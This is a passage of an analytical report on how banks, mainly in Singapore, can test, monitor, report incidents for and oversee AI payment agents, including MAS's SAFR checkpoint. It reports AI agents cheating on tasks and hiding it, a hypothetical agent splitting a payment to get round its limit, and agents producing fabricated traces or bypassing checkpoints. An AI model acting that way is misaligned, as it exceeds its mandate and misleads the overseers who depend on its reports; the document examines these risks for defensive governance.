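AI models can differ widely in ways that an accuracy test would miss. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using,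 then finished without reporting it.

Cheating rates also differ between models from the same company. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November, and they cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 per cent of runs respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Upgrading from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reduced an agent's cheating, but a bank that switched between the two Google models to save money could easily have ended up with the one that cheats more.

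Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these figures, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers and gains when people worry about how models behave. It says it funds its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its scores are also imprecise, because it ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A bank could not safely choose between two models based on scores of 4 and 6 per cent, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be chance. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also found models cheating in its evaluations. It treats its figures as lower-bound estimates, because the automated monitor that reads the models' steps may miss cases.

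The bank also can't multiply 2,000 payments by these rates to predict how often its own agent would cheat, because the scenarios contain an opportunity to cheat and many invoices don't. The bank's usual test measures only results, so it could miss cheating. An agent told to clear the queue by five o'clock might mark an invoice as paid without paying it, or skip the balance check, and still score well on reading account numbers. Before swapping models, the bank should compare the steps each one takes and include some tasks that the agent can't complete honestly. An agent passes these tasks by reporting that it could not finish them.

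### Testing after release

Since an agent's behaviour can change without any decision by the bank, testing has to continue while the agent is in use. The bank could first release a new version to 5 per cent of invoices, which is 100 a day. The faulty version would then have caused one or two wrong payments a day instead of 30. A staged release works only for changes the bank knows about.

For the others, the bank could test the agent each morning before the first payment by having it read 200 old invoices and comparing its answers with the accounts the suppliers confirmed. The model would read only 10 per cent more invoices. If an update arrived during the day, the bank would probably learn of it the next morning, after about 30 wrong payments at most.

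The bank then has to decide how many errors should stop the agent. Suppose the agent normally misreads one invoice in 1,000. By chance alone, it would misread at least one of the 200 on about 18 per cent of mornings, and at least two on fewer than 2 per cent. With the faulty version, it would misread at least one on 96 per cent of mornings and at least two on 83 per cent. A sensible rule would be that a clerk investigates a single error immediately and the agent stops automatically at two. The 200 invoices should change from day to day and include recent layouts, so a clerk has to confirm a few of the newest account numbers by hand.

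The industry's replies to MAS show some reluctance to do this kind of checking where a supplier runs the system. IMAS's *Response to Consultation Report* (2026) asks MAS to confirm that firms can rely on suppliers' own reports and data to meet the proposed monitoring duty. ASIFMA wants firms to be able to use contractual assurances and other controls where they can't monitor a system directly. Both requests make sense for uptime, which a supplier can measure better than its customers, but a model provider doesn't know which account number an agent should have used.

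## Incident reporting

When a bank finds that its agent has gone wrong, it has to decide whether to tell its supervisor. That decision depends on a few terms in the rules, which supervisors wrote mainly with system outages and intrusions in mind.

### Triggers and deadlines

According to Tripwire's summary of the Notice that took effect on 10 May 2024, a bank in Singapore must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a relevant incident and send a root-cause report within 14 days. Lim, Alfred and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, give the same 14-day deadline and add that the report must analyse the incident's impact.

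The parallel Notice for firms that deal in digital payment tokens, such as cryptocurrency, has the same deadlines. Under it, a firm must report an IT security incident or a system malfunction if the effect on its operations is "severe and widespread" or if its service to customers suffers materially. MAS may allow more than 14 days for the second report, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Digital Payment Token Service Providers to Comply with Enhanced Technology Risk Management*.

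MAS limits unscheduled downtime to four hours for each critical system in any 12 months. The limit covers downtime that affects a bank's operations or its service to customers, according to MAS's *Response To Media Queries* (2023), issued after disruptions at DBS and Citibank.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | First notice | Follow-up report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | System malfunction or IT security incident with a severe and widespread impact on operations, or a material impact on service to customers | As soon as possible, and within one hour of discovery | Root cause and impact, within 14 days of discovery or longer if MAS allows |
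| Hong Kong | "Significant incident", IT-related fraud or major security breach | Promptly | No standard deadline |
| India (2016 framework) | Unusual cyber incidents, including attempts that failed | Two to six hours | Updates as the investigation proceeds |
| Malaysia (2023 edition) | Cyber incidents affecting the bank | Immediately | When the investigation ends |

The Hong Kong triggers come from *Cyber incident reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm RPC, and the word "promptly" comes from the HKMA module on cyber risk. The Indian row follows the RBI's 2016 cyber security framework, and the Malaysian row follows the 2023 edition of BNM's technology policy. Both supervisors have since reissued their technology rules, so a bank should check those two rows against the current texts. BNM's 2023 edition also capped unplanned downtime that affects customers at four hours in 12 months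 and 120 minutes per incident.

MAS's draft of its first technology Notice would have given banks 30 minutes to report every IT security incident, according to PwC's *Technology Risk Management* (2013). The final version gave them an hour and covered only serious incidents. Softpedia's *Singapore Financial Institutions Ordered to Disclose Security Incidents Within 1 Hour* gave isolated ATM outages as an example of incidents that banks did not have to report.

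Most of the published cases are outages. Between 2018 and April 2023, seven banks in Singapore reported 17 digital banking disruptions that lasted more than an hour, according to a statement on Mondo Visione. Most ended within two to four hours, and the causes included badly managed upgrades, software bugs and wrong settings.

Hong Kong's cases look similar. In the HKMA's base text, the 2010 circular *Incident response and management procedures*, its deputy chief executive accepted that every incident is different (Yuen, 2010). A later letter reminding banks of that circular dealt with interruptions to services such as online banking and ATMs. Another letter dealt with payments, where IT malfunctions had mostly caused banks to miss the cut-off times for processing, as QA Financial's *Hong Kong regulator urges better testing for payments* reported. The invented agent would have met every cut-off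 but paid the wrong people.

### Ninety wrong payments against each trigger

Over three days the agent made about 6,000 payments and sent 90 to the wrong accounts, with no outage and no intruder.

The downtime limit is the easiest test. The agent was available throughout, so the bank used none of its four hours.

The definition of an IT security incident requires a security breach, such as hacking, intrusion or a denial-of-service attack, that affects a critical system or compromises customer information. Most lawyers would say a payment to the wrong recipient is not a breach, because nobody broke in and the bank's controls worked as designed, even though the recipient may see the client's name and an invoice number.

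If a fraudster had designed the invoices to mislead the model, the answer would probably change. The definition's examples aren't exhaustive, and tricking an agent into paying a criminal's account is close to hacking it. On the first morning, though, the bank has 90 unusual payments and doesn't know whether the layout with two account numbers came from a redesign or a criminal, so it would be prudent to report the incident before classifying it.

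In Hong Kong, the only test is whether the incident is "significant". An incident can be significant without an outage, and a bank that had mistakenly paid 90 strangers would find it hard to tell its supervisor that the matter was minor. In India and Malaysia, the test is whether it is a "cyber" incident, and a mistake with no attacker isn't one in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Is it a "system malfunction"?

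Singapore's other trigger is a system malfunction, which PwC says was defined in 2013 as the failure of any of the institution's critical systems. If the payments agent isn't a critical system, perhaps because the old team of clerks is still in place, its payment errors don't count as a malfunction, however many there are. If it is critical, the result depends on whether "failure" covers a system that runs but gives wrong results.

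The duties around the definition support the narrow reading, because requirements to recover within four hours and limit downtime make sense only for a system that has gone down. A bank could also fairly argue that a rule whose breach can cost S$1 million needs clearer wording.

The wording supports the wide reading. MAS uses "downtime" elsewhere in the same Notice to mean that a system is unavailable, so "failure" and "malfunction" presumably cover more than that. The trigger also depends on harm to customers, which can occur while the software is running. And MAS wants early notice so that it can judge whether other banks face the same problem, which they might if they rent the same model.

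The wide reading seems better, but it needs a limit. An agent that normally misreads one invoice in 1,000 makes two wrong payments on an ordinary day, which nobody would call a malfunction. The malfunction is the rise to 1.5 per cent. A bank can apply the wide reading only if it has measured the agent's normal error rate and written down how large an increase counts as a malfunction.

A malfunction still has to be serious enough to report. The 90 errors didn't have a severe and widespread impact on the bank's operations, so the bank would have to decide whether they materially affected its service to customers. MAS expects token firms to set up a process for identifying their own threshold for a severe and widespread impact, according to Linklaters' *Implementation of the Technology and Cyber Risk Measures for DPT Services*. If a bank does the same and measures impact as a share of payments,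 the 90 errors will look trivial at 1.5 per cent. But if all 90 invoices belonged to one building contractor, its suppliers might stop delivering to its sites. A threshold for agents should therefore take into account the harm to the worst-affected client.

### When the hour starts

Suppose the provider's update reached the agent at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the first client phoned at 9 a.m. on Thursday to say a supplier hadn't received its money. By 3 p.m. that day, the bank had searched its records and found all 90 payments.

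| If the hour runs from | Time | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| The first faulty reading | Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| The first complaint | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 10 a.m. |
| The bank's finding that the incident is serious | Thursday, 3 p.m. | Thursday, 4 p.m. |

The duty starts with discovery, whenever the incident occurred, so the hour doesn't run from Monday. PwC explains "upon discovery" as the point at which the institution has established that the nature and magnitude of an incident meet the Notice's criteria, which supports the latest of the three times.

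ASIFMA asked MAS for much the same thing in July 2026. Its members object to a fixed one-hour deadline that starts at initial discovery, which they say leads to premature or inaccurate reports. They want the clock to start once a firm has found the incident to be material, and they cite European Union and British rules that allow 24 hours. They give the example of a database error that a routine restart would normally clear. If the restart fails and the error becomes serious, the firm has already missed a deadline counted from the original error.

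The example is a good one, and the 2013 explanation would already cover it. The members still raise the point, which suggests that they don't think they can rely on the explanation. MAS could settle the matter by putting the explanation in the Notice.

A late start has its own weakness, because the Notice, as PwC describes it, doesn't limit how long a bank may take to assess an incident. If five clients phone five different managers, each manager may see one mistyped account number and fix it, and the hour for reporting never begins because nobody is assessing an incident. The HKMA found a similar problem in payment incidents at Hong Kong banks. Staff focused mostly on recovering the system and didn't tell management in good time, so contingency plans started late and many payments missed the deadline, according to Vixio's *HKMA Shares 'Sound Practices' As It Ramps Up Payment Operations Oversight*.

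A bank with a payments agent should set its own limit. For instance, if the agent sends two payments to the wrong account in a day, a named manager could be required to search for others within two hours. With that limit, the bank in the example would have had its answer by late morning on Thursday, as long as someone was counting complaints across all its clients.

### What MAS's June 2026 proposal adds

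According to Rahmat Lim, MAS has observed that inadequate monitoring, delayed detection or slow response led to several major IT incidents. It therefore wants continuous monitoring, with alert thresholds and procedures for responding to alerts. For the payments agent, an alert would move discovery from Thursday to Monday, though the time on Monday would depend on which indicator triggers it.

Suppose the bank counts payments to accounts that the client has never paid. If new suppliers normally account for about 100 a day, the fault would raise the count to about 130. The normal count varies by chance, so an alert at 126 would go off needlessly once or twice a year, and it would catch the fault on the first day only about 60 per cent of the time.

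If the bank instead counted only invoices that give a new account number for a supplier the client has paid before, it might see four a day, because companies seldom change banks. The fault would add almost 30 a day, so an alert set at ten invoices would go off after about two and a half hours, when the agent had made about nine wrong payments. False alarms would come about twice a year. The two indicators would satisfy MAS's proposal equally well.

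ASIFMA worries that the proposal creates unrealistic expectations, because some attacks get past any monitoring. That is true of novel attacks, but payments staff have been taught to look out for changes to a supplier's account number.

MAS would also require procedures for collecting and preserving evidence, communicating with customers and promptly telling senior management about an IT incident. ASIFMA points out that the draft doesn't define "IT incident", so the duties could apply to every minor fault. It wants firms to decide when they need to preserve evidence, which it associates with cyber attacks and investigations. This is reasonable for a server, but a bank that waits to see whether an incident involving an agent is serious may lose the evidence if, in the meantime, the provider withdraws the model version or an engineer edits the agent's instructions.

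The proposed change on downtime has the oddest effects. MAS found that some institutions left out partial and intermittent disruptions when adding up downtime against the four-hour annual limit, and proposes to state that these count. A client whose invoices the agent misreads has arguably lost the service, even though other clients still have it. If that is a partial disruption, the hypothetical incident's three working days amount to 24 hours of downtime at eight hours a day, six times the limit.

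ASIFMA asks for examples of what does and doesn't count as downtime, and at least one should involve a system that runs but gives wrong results. It would be better to report such an event as an incident but leave it out of the downtime total. The downtime limit is meant to make banks invest in backup systems that take over during an outage, and a backup running the same model would make the same mistakes.

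Stopping a faulty agent, however, does look like downtime. Suppose the alert goes off at 11.30 on Monday morning and the bank halts the agent until the end of the day. This protects clients, but it makes a critical system unavailable for five and a half hours, which exceeds the bank's four-hour limit for the year. If the bank had let the agent run, the agent would have misdirected about 80 more payments, but on the current reading the bank would have used none of its four hours. The rule therefore penalises the safer choice, which will eventually influence someone's decision.

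ASIFMA suggests that a failure shouldn't count if customers have another way to get what they asked for. That would help here if the bank has a substitute, such as the previous version of the model or enough clerks to do the work. MAS could go further and exempt a deliberate halt that a bank ends as soon as it has checked the agent.

### What nobody has to report

Better monitoring can leave MAS unaware of faults. If the bank stops the agent after nine wrong payments and recovers the money the same afternoon, no client suffers a material impact and MAS never learns of the fault. If the bank had not caught it, the same fault would have caused 90 wrong payments. Four other banks may be renting the same model.

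Supervisors have sometimes asked banks to report near misses. According to PwC, the 2013 version of MAS's guidelines asked an institution to inform MAS as soon as possible when a critical system switched over to its disaster recovery system, even though customers might notice nothing. The RBI's 2016 framework covered failed cyber attacks. Both treat an event as informative because a safeguard had to work, which is also the case when an AI agent is halted.

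Small errors spread over many customers also go unreported. Two wrong payments a day add up to 500 in a working year, more than five times the number in the incident, but no single day's errors would exceed a sensible reporting threshold. Exempting isolated faults makes sense for ATMs, because a jammed machine in one street is little evidence of a problem in the next. But when banks share a model, its errors can have a common cause. Each bank sees only a handful of seemingly unrelated mistakes, and only someone with all the banks' figures could see the pattern.

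The most worrying case may be an agent that exceeds its mandate without causing any loss. Suppose a client uploads an invoice for S$80,000, which is above the agent's main limit. The agent should queue it for staff, but the queue is long and the invoice is due, so the agent makes two payments of S$40,000. The supplier receives the right amount on time. Singapore's rules don't require a report, because no system failed, nobody broke in and no customer suffered. But the agent has found a way around its limit, and it can split the payment on a forged invoice in the same way.

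A bank that looks only for losses could miss this. It should search its payments for pairs to the same account that total more than S$50,000, and treat any pair the agent created as a separate incident, with a named manager and a written explanation.

### What a log must hold

To explain such a case, the bank needs to know what the agent did and what information it had at the time. MAS's technology Notice has long required a report on root causes. Under the earlier version, according to an article in Financier Worldwide, the report had to cover the causes in detail, the impact on operations, customers and compliance, and the remedies. A list of completed payments would support only the part about impact.

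| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The invoice as the client uploaded it, and the exact text or image that went to the model |
| What instructions did it have? | The standing instructions and the contents of its memory at that minute |
| Which model answered? | The provider's version number and the settings |
| What did it do on the way? | Every request to other software and every reply, in order and with times |
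| What could it have done? | Its permissions and limits at that minute, and the result of any runtime check |
| Did a person intervene? | Who, when, and what was on their screen |

A log should record enough for someone to repeat the decision. In the invented case, the bank could send one of the 90 invoices 20 times to both the old and new versions of the model, with the same instructions and settings. If the old version finds the right account every time and the new one almost never does, the update caused the error. If both get it wrong half the time, the bank should look for another cause, perhaps in how its own software scans the page. Running each version once would not be enough, since a model's answers vary.

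This comparison is possible only while the provider still offers the old version, so the bank should run it in the first few days and write it up later. ASIFMA asks that incident reports focus on the effect on the firm, because firms seldom have information about a supplier's problems early on. That is fair for the first notice, but it would leave the cause out of the report due after 14 days unless the bank had run this kind of comparison itself.

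An agent's explanation of why it chose an account number is weak evidence if the model writes it after the event, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the number. The bank should keep any reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. That reasoning is more useful, but it may still omit factors that affected the choice, so an investigator can treat it as a lead to check against the other records.

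Even a perfect log won't show why the new version reads the layout differently, because the cause is inside the provider's model. The bank's report can still identify causes the bank can fix, such as the lack of notice of updates and the missing check on account numbers.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each payment leaves one megabyte of records, including the image of the invoice, 2,000 payments a day take up two gigabytes, and a year's records fit on one ordinary disk. Security is harder, because the log holds every client's invoices in one place. The bank has to protect it as carefully as the payment system and keep the agent from reading it.

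### Reports on AI incidents and the fear of too many

In August 2025 an AI committee set up by the RBI recommended a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents in finance, with tolerance for firms that report in good faith. The system would fill a gap, because a bank's agent can repeatedly break its limits without the bank having to report it to its supervisor.

The industry group ASIFMA warns that counting partial and intermittent disruptions could make firms record, and possibly report, large numbers of low-impact events. It wants reports only where the effect on operations or customers is material. If the payments bank reported each wrong payment separately, one agent would generate 500 reports a year, and a bank with 20 similar agents would send 10,000. MAS could not read them all and might miss the important ones.

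The published figures don't suggest that supervisors are currently overwhelmed by incident reports. Seventeen disruptions from seven banks in a little over five years is about one per bank every two years. The count leaves out shorter disruptions and other kinds of incident, but it suggests that supervisors could handle more reports if those reports were useful.

A sensible arrangement would separate urgent reports from the rest. A bank would report within hours if an agent had caused material harm, or if the fault appeared to come from a model that other banks also use, even if the bank's own safeguards had caught the fault in time. The early notice could be two sentences that name the provider and version and confirm that the bank has stopped the agent. ASIFMA's point about inaccurate early reports is much weaker if the first message contains only what the bank already knows.

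Everything else could go into a quarterly summary of the error rate, the number of times the agent was halted, and each occasion on which it exceeded its mandate. Banks that monitor their agents properly would already have these numbers. If error rates rose at six banks, MAS would see the pattern in their summaries even if each bank had thought its own increase too small to mention.

Since 1 February 2026, institutions have submitted the urgent reports through MAS's online platform on a revised template, which borrows from an international format designed by the Financial Stability Board, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). MAS could add fields for the model provider, the version and the date of the last change. A bank could fill these in within a minute, and they would let MAS sort incidents by model.

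Reports are useful to other banks only if the supervisor passes on what it learns. The HKMA has done this with a newsletter. In *Operational Incidents Watch Issue No. 5* (2016), it told senior managers to have their business lines review controls in light of other banks' incidents. A newsletter could warn banks about agents that split payments, but it would be too slow for a faulty model update, which can do damage in three days. A supervisor would need to alert other banks to such an update the day it heard of it.

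## Human approval and responsibility for what an agent does

The hypothetical bank reports its 90 wrong payments and apologises to each client in its own name. An agent can't pay compensation or lose a licence. People at the bank have to answer for what the agent did, which is fair only if they had some control over it. Their control depends on how many of the agent's 2,000 daily payments they can check and how carefully they check them.

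### Who answers for an agent

A bank that agrees to carry out a client's instructions owes the client the same duty whether a clerk, a script or an agent does the work. Supervisors take the same view. At the Asian Financial Forum in January 2026, Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, said the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused the problems it finds in a bank's internal controls (The Standard, 2026). He also told banks to move fast with the technology.

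Chan was talking about internal controls, so his statement doesn't mean that every error by an agent is a breach. A bank that knows its agent misreads one invoice in 1,000, and finds and corrects those errors, is in a much better position than a bank that doesn't track its agent's errors.

MAS's Technology Risk Management Guidelines make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing technology risk. For an agent, that should include deciding how much money it may move without a person's approval. A board that approves only "the use of AI in payments" in effect leaves an engineer to choose that limit, for example S$50,000.

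Under MAS's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since September 2021, a bank in Singapore should also identify its senior managers, make clear what each one is responsible for, and ensure that they are fit for the role. The Guidelines also cover "material risk personnel", whose decisions could seriously harm the bank or many of its customers. An agent that releases payments could cause the same kind of harm, but it isn't personnel, and character checks and bonus cuts don't work on software. The manager who decided what the agent may do on its own should be responsible for what it does.

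Hong Kong's manager-in-charge regime is of limited help in assigning responsibility for a bank's agents. The Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates the securities industry, introduced it in 2017, and under it each licensed firm names a manager for each of eight core functions, including information technology. The HKMA applies a similar scheme to banks, but only to their securities business, so it would cover an agent that places clients' share orders but not one that pays invoices. For ordinary banking, the Banking Ordinance requires a bank to notify the HKMA of the managers principally responsible for its main business lines, its computer systems and certain other functions. At least two of those managers would have some responsibility for the agent that pays invoices.

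Since July 2024, South Korea's law on the governance of financial companies has required banks to draw up a "responsibility map" that assigns internal control duties to named executives.

Even when managers are named, a fault can be left with no one responsible for it. In the invented incident, the procurement team signed the contract that let the provider update the model, the IT department ran the software around it, and the payments department set the limit. All three could truthfully say that their own part worked. One manager, probably the head of corporate payments, should therefore take formal responsibility for the whole agent and have the authority to switch it off or refuse a new model. LatticeFlow AI, which publishes a catalogue of controls for agents, suggests tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A chain of supervising agents has to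 end with a person, because only a human can answer a bank supervisor's questions.

That person also needs to understand the agent, because a head of payments who can't explain why a model update matters is unlikely to refuse one. Chris Yip of BOC Hong Kong told the same forum that agentic AI saves time but makes it harder to find staff who deeply understand how the models work.

### What human oversight costs

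A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise the agent with the power to stop it, or review its work afterwards. Banks often call all of these "human oversight", although they differ greatly in cost and catch different errors.

Approval before each payment takes the most staff time. Checking all 2,000 payments at three minutes each would use up the 100 hours a day that the agent saved. If 10 per cent of payments exceed S$50,000, checking only those 200 would take ten hours, a little more than one clerk's day. This would protect the largest sums but would have caught none of the 90 wrong payments.

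Supervision needs fewer staff because one person can watch the whole flow of payments. However, the agent makes a payment about every 14 seconds in an eight-hour day, so another 12 go out while the supervisor spends three minutes on one invoice. The supervisor therefore has to rely on alerts, and stopping the agent does not recover payments already sent.

A short delay makes that power more useful. The alert on changed account numbers would have gone off after about two and a half hours and nine wrong payments. If the payment system had held each payment for two hours, seven of the nine would still have been waiting. Invoices usually fall due on a date, so a two-hour delay would matter little to clients.

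Stopping an agent partway through its work can also leave tasks unfinished and records out of date. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. The payments agent releases the money before it marks the invoice as paid. If someone stops it between those two steps and then restarts it, it could pay the same invoice twice.

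Reviewing payments after they are made can't prevent the errors it finds, but it can prevent later ones. If a clerk spent five hours each evening checking 100 randomly chosen payments, the chance of finding at least one error would be 78 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent by the second.

| Form of oversight | Staff hours a day | Effect on the 90 wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 100 | Clerks see all 90 before the money leaves |
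| Approve only payments above S$50,000 | 10 | None |
| Supervise, with alerts and power to stop | 8 | Stops the fault on the first morning if the alert tracks changed account numbers |
| Review 100 random payments each evening | 5 | Probably finds the fault after about 30 wrong payments |

The bank could combine the last three for 23 hours a day, or about three clerks.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

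People who check a machine's work tend to accept its answers, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The table, however, assumes that a clerk who looks at a wrong payment will notice it.

A 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, by Dratsch and colleagues, measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, among 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. A payments clerk checking an agent's transfers should do better, because comparing account numbers is easier than reading a mammogram, but experience reduced the radiologists' bias without removing it.

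Rare errors are also easy to miss. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. The faulty agent's errors were about as rare, at 1.5 per cent of payments. If clerks missed them at a similar rate, about 27 of the 90 errors would have got through even with the full 100 hours of checking.

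A bank can let most payments through at full speed and slow down only the few that deserve attention. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that human review has become "ceremonial" because people can't work at machine speed and competition stops companies from slowing the machines. For payments, that is too pessimistic. The piece has a better point about blame. If 200 payments reach a clerk an hour before the deadline, the clerk has 18 seconds to approve each one, and the approval mainly records who signed. The manager who set that pace should answer for the result.

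IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a consultancy's paper on managing model risk, discusses automation bias alongside the design of human oversight. A bank can do most about this bias through design. If the screen shows the account number the agent chose next to an "approve" button, the clerk will probably press the button. If it shows only the invoice and the clerk has to type the number, she reads the invoice independently and software can compare her entry with the agent's. She might still choose the wrong number on an invoice that lists two, so after she types her answer, the screen should also show the account the client paid last time.

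The bank could test how well its reviewers catch errors by adding four invented wrong payments to the queue each day and blocking them from going out. This would take 12 minutes a day and produce 200 results after 50 working days. If a clerk caught 190 of them, her approval would be a real control. If she caught 90, the bank should stop describing her approval as a safeguard, and should examine the review screen and her workload before blaming her.

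### SAFR's checkpoint

SAFR, the July white paper from MAS and industry, assumes that agents make so many decisions so quickly that traditional oversight of each action is "operationally impossible" (quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*). The payments bank could oversee each action, but doing so would be pointless because it would need as many clerks as it had before. SAFR proposes that software check every action and refer only some to a person.

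MAS wrote the paper with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). It has no legal force, so a bank that ignores SAFR does not breach any rule, but MAS told parliament in August that its AI guidelines do cover agents.

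The paper identifies three weaknesses in banks' current controls, which Boksic (2026) summarises in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*. Model teams test before launch and auditors check afterwards, but nobody checks when the agent acts. When an agent refers something to a person, it sends an email or raises a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Each bank has built its own safeguards, which don't work with anyone else's.

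Under SAFR, an agent can't act until its proposal has passed a checkpoint. The proposal arrives as a structured record called a governance envelope, which states what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For a payment, the envelope would hold the amount, the payee and the account number, along with a trace of the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. The checkpoint then works in four stages:

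1. It verifies the agent's identity against a registry before it looks at anything else.
2. It retrieves the controls that apply from a rulebook. The bank fills this with its own policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and the customer's mandate.
3. A "disposition engine" tests the proposal against those controls and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed under observation.
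4. It writes the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

Some of the controls have a definite result, such as whether a payment is within a limit. Others concern the AI itself, such as whether the evidence is good enough, and often produce only a probability. The bank sets the outcomes based on how easily it could reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly a mistake would hurt the customer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action looks. "Observe" would suit a transfer between two accounts owned by the same client, because the transfer is easy to reverse. It would suit a payment to an outside account less well, because the money is much harder to get back and observing amounts to reviewing the payment afterwards.

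The log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. This would help the bank settle who was responsible for a wrong payment. If the payment went through because no rule covered it, the manager who signed the rulebook has to explain the omission. If a rule sent it to a clerk who approved it in four seconds, the bank could see this in the log.

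According to Fintech News Singapore, banks can build the checkpoint by having the agent produce the envelope before each action, or by having a gateway intercept the requests that an existing agent sends to other software. An agent that writes its own envelope can explain its purpose, but the explanation may be false. The white paper acknowledges that hidden instructions in a document could lead an agent to produce a trace that is consistent but fabricated. Boksic recommends checking the trace against an independent record of the agent's requests. His company sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound, and the payment system's log could serve the same purpose. A gateway receives the real request but may not receive the reason for it.

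### What the trials involved

Industry members have applied SAFR in three areas, including payments and treasury, where agents executed routine transactions within mandates set in advance. Trials in wealth management and client work covered document reviews and drafts, within set boundaries. The paper's case studies come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. They span corporate banking, wealth management and insurance (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

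Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists the reported benefits as less friction in payments, faster and more consistent compliance review, and more productive client staff. These are mostly benefits of using agents, rather than of the checkpoint. To judge the checkpoint, a bank would want to know how many wrong actions it stopped, how many harmless ones it delayed, and how often a person overruled it.

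The three areas also place different demands on a checkpoint. A banker can still correct an agent's poorly drafted client letter before sending it, but the checkpoint may be the last chance to stop a payment that has gone wrong. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* says that SAFR treats agents as an execution risk as much as a model risk, and that distinction matters most for payments.

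### The misread invoice at the checkpoint

Suppose a building contractor uploads a supplier's invoice for S$12,400. The invoice shows two account numbers, the supplier's current one and one belonging to a company that formerly collected payments for it. The updated model picks the old account, and the agent proposes a payment to it.

| What the checkpoint tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Is this a registered agent? | Passes, because the agent is genuine |
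| May it make this payment, and is the amount within its limit? | Passes, because S$12,400 is well under S$50,000 |
| Does the evidence support the payment? | Probably passes, because the account number does appear on the invoice |
| Is the payee within the mandate? | Passes if the mandate names the supplier; fails if it lists the supplier's account number |
| Is anything unusual? | Depends on whether the bank compares the account with the last one the client paid |

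A bank could install all of SAFR's components and still send a payment to the wrong account. Of the five, the evidence test is the most likely to give false assurance. Software can confirm that every account number the agent uses is printed on the invoice, but this catches only invented numbers, not a wrong choice between two real ones. A mandate to "pay the contractor's approved suppliers" doesn't prevent this error either, because the name on the payment is correct.

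If the alert on changed account numbers became a rule, the checkpoint would escalate any payment that gives a known supplier a new account number, which would catch nearly all the errors. A clerk would review about four invoices on an ordinary day, taking 12 minutes, and about 34 on the first day of the fault, taking an hour and 42 minutes. The rule would miss errors on a new supplier's first invoice, because there is no earlier account number to compare. These would make up about one or two of each day's 30 errors, and the bank could catch them by also sending first payments to a clerk.

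To settle the question reliably, the clerk should then phone the supplier on a number from the client's earlier records, because a fraudster who changed the account number on an invoice would have changed the phone number too.

SAFR thus gives the bank a place to put the right rules, but the bank has to come up with them. Many useful rules come from experience with payments and would have worked just as well before AI. Others have to cover more than a single action. For example, a rule on the total paid to one account would catch an agent that splits a large invoice to stay under its per-payment limit.

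### When the checkpoint itself fails

A runtime check works only if it can stop the action. *The AI Intervention Layer*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, observes that many companies can score a risk or detect an anomaly, but the work continues because nothing connects the decision to the live process. In the payments bank, the payment system should refuse any instruction that lacks the checkpoint's approval. If the agent can reach the payment system by another route, it can bypass the checkpoint.

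ISACA also warns that a check can be so strict that people lose patience with it, or so weak that it only records what happened. Suppose the bank escalated every invoice on which the model had less than 99 per cent confidence in at least one field, and that this covered 30 per cent of invoices. Clerks would receive 600 invoices a day, nearly all of them correct, and checking them would take 30 hours of work. They would learn to approve invoices without looking, and the few wrong ones would go through with a human signature.

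The bank must also decide in advance what happens when the checkpoint breaks down or nobody answers an escalation. In both cases, the default should be not to pay. If a payment reaches a clerk's queue at 4.45 p.m. and nobody has reviewed it by the 5 p.m. deadline, the bank should hold it. A late payment may cost the client a fee and strain its relationship with the payee, but the bank can compensate the client more easily than it can recover money from a stranger. Halting payments when the checkpoint fails may count as downtime, so the bank needs staff or a second checkpoint ready to take over.

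### How tight the limits should be

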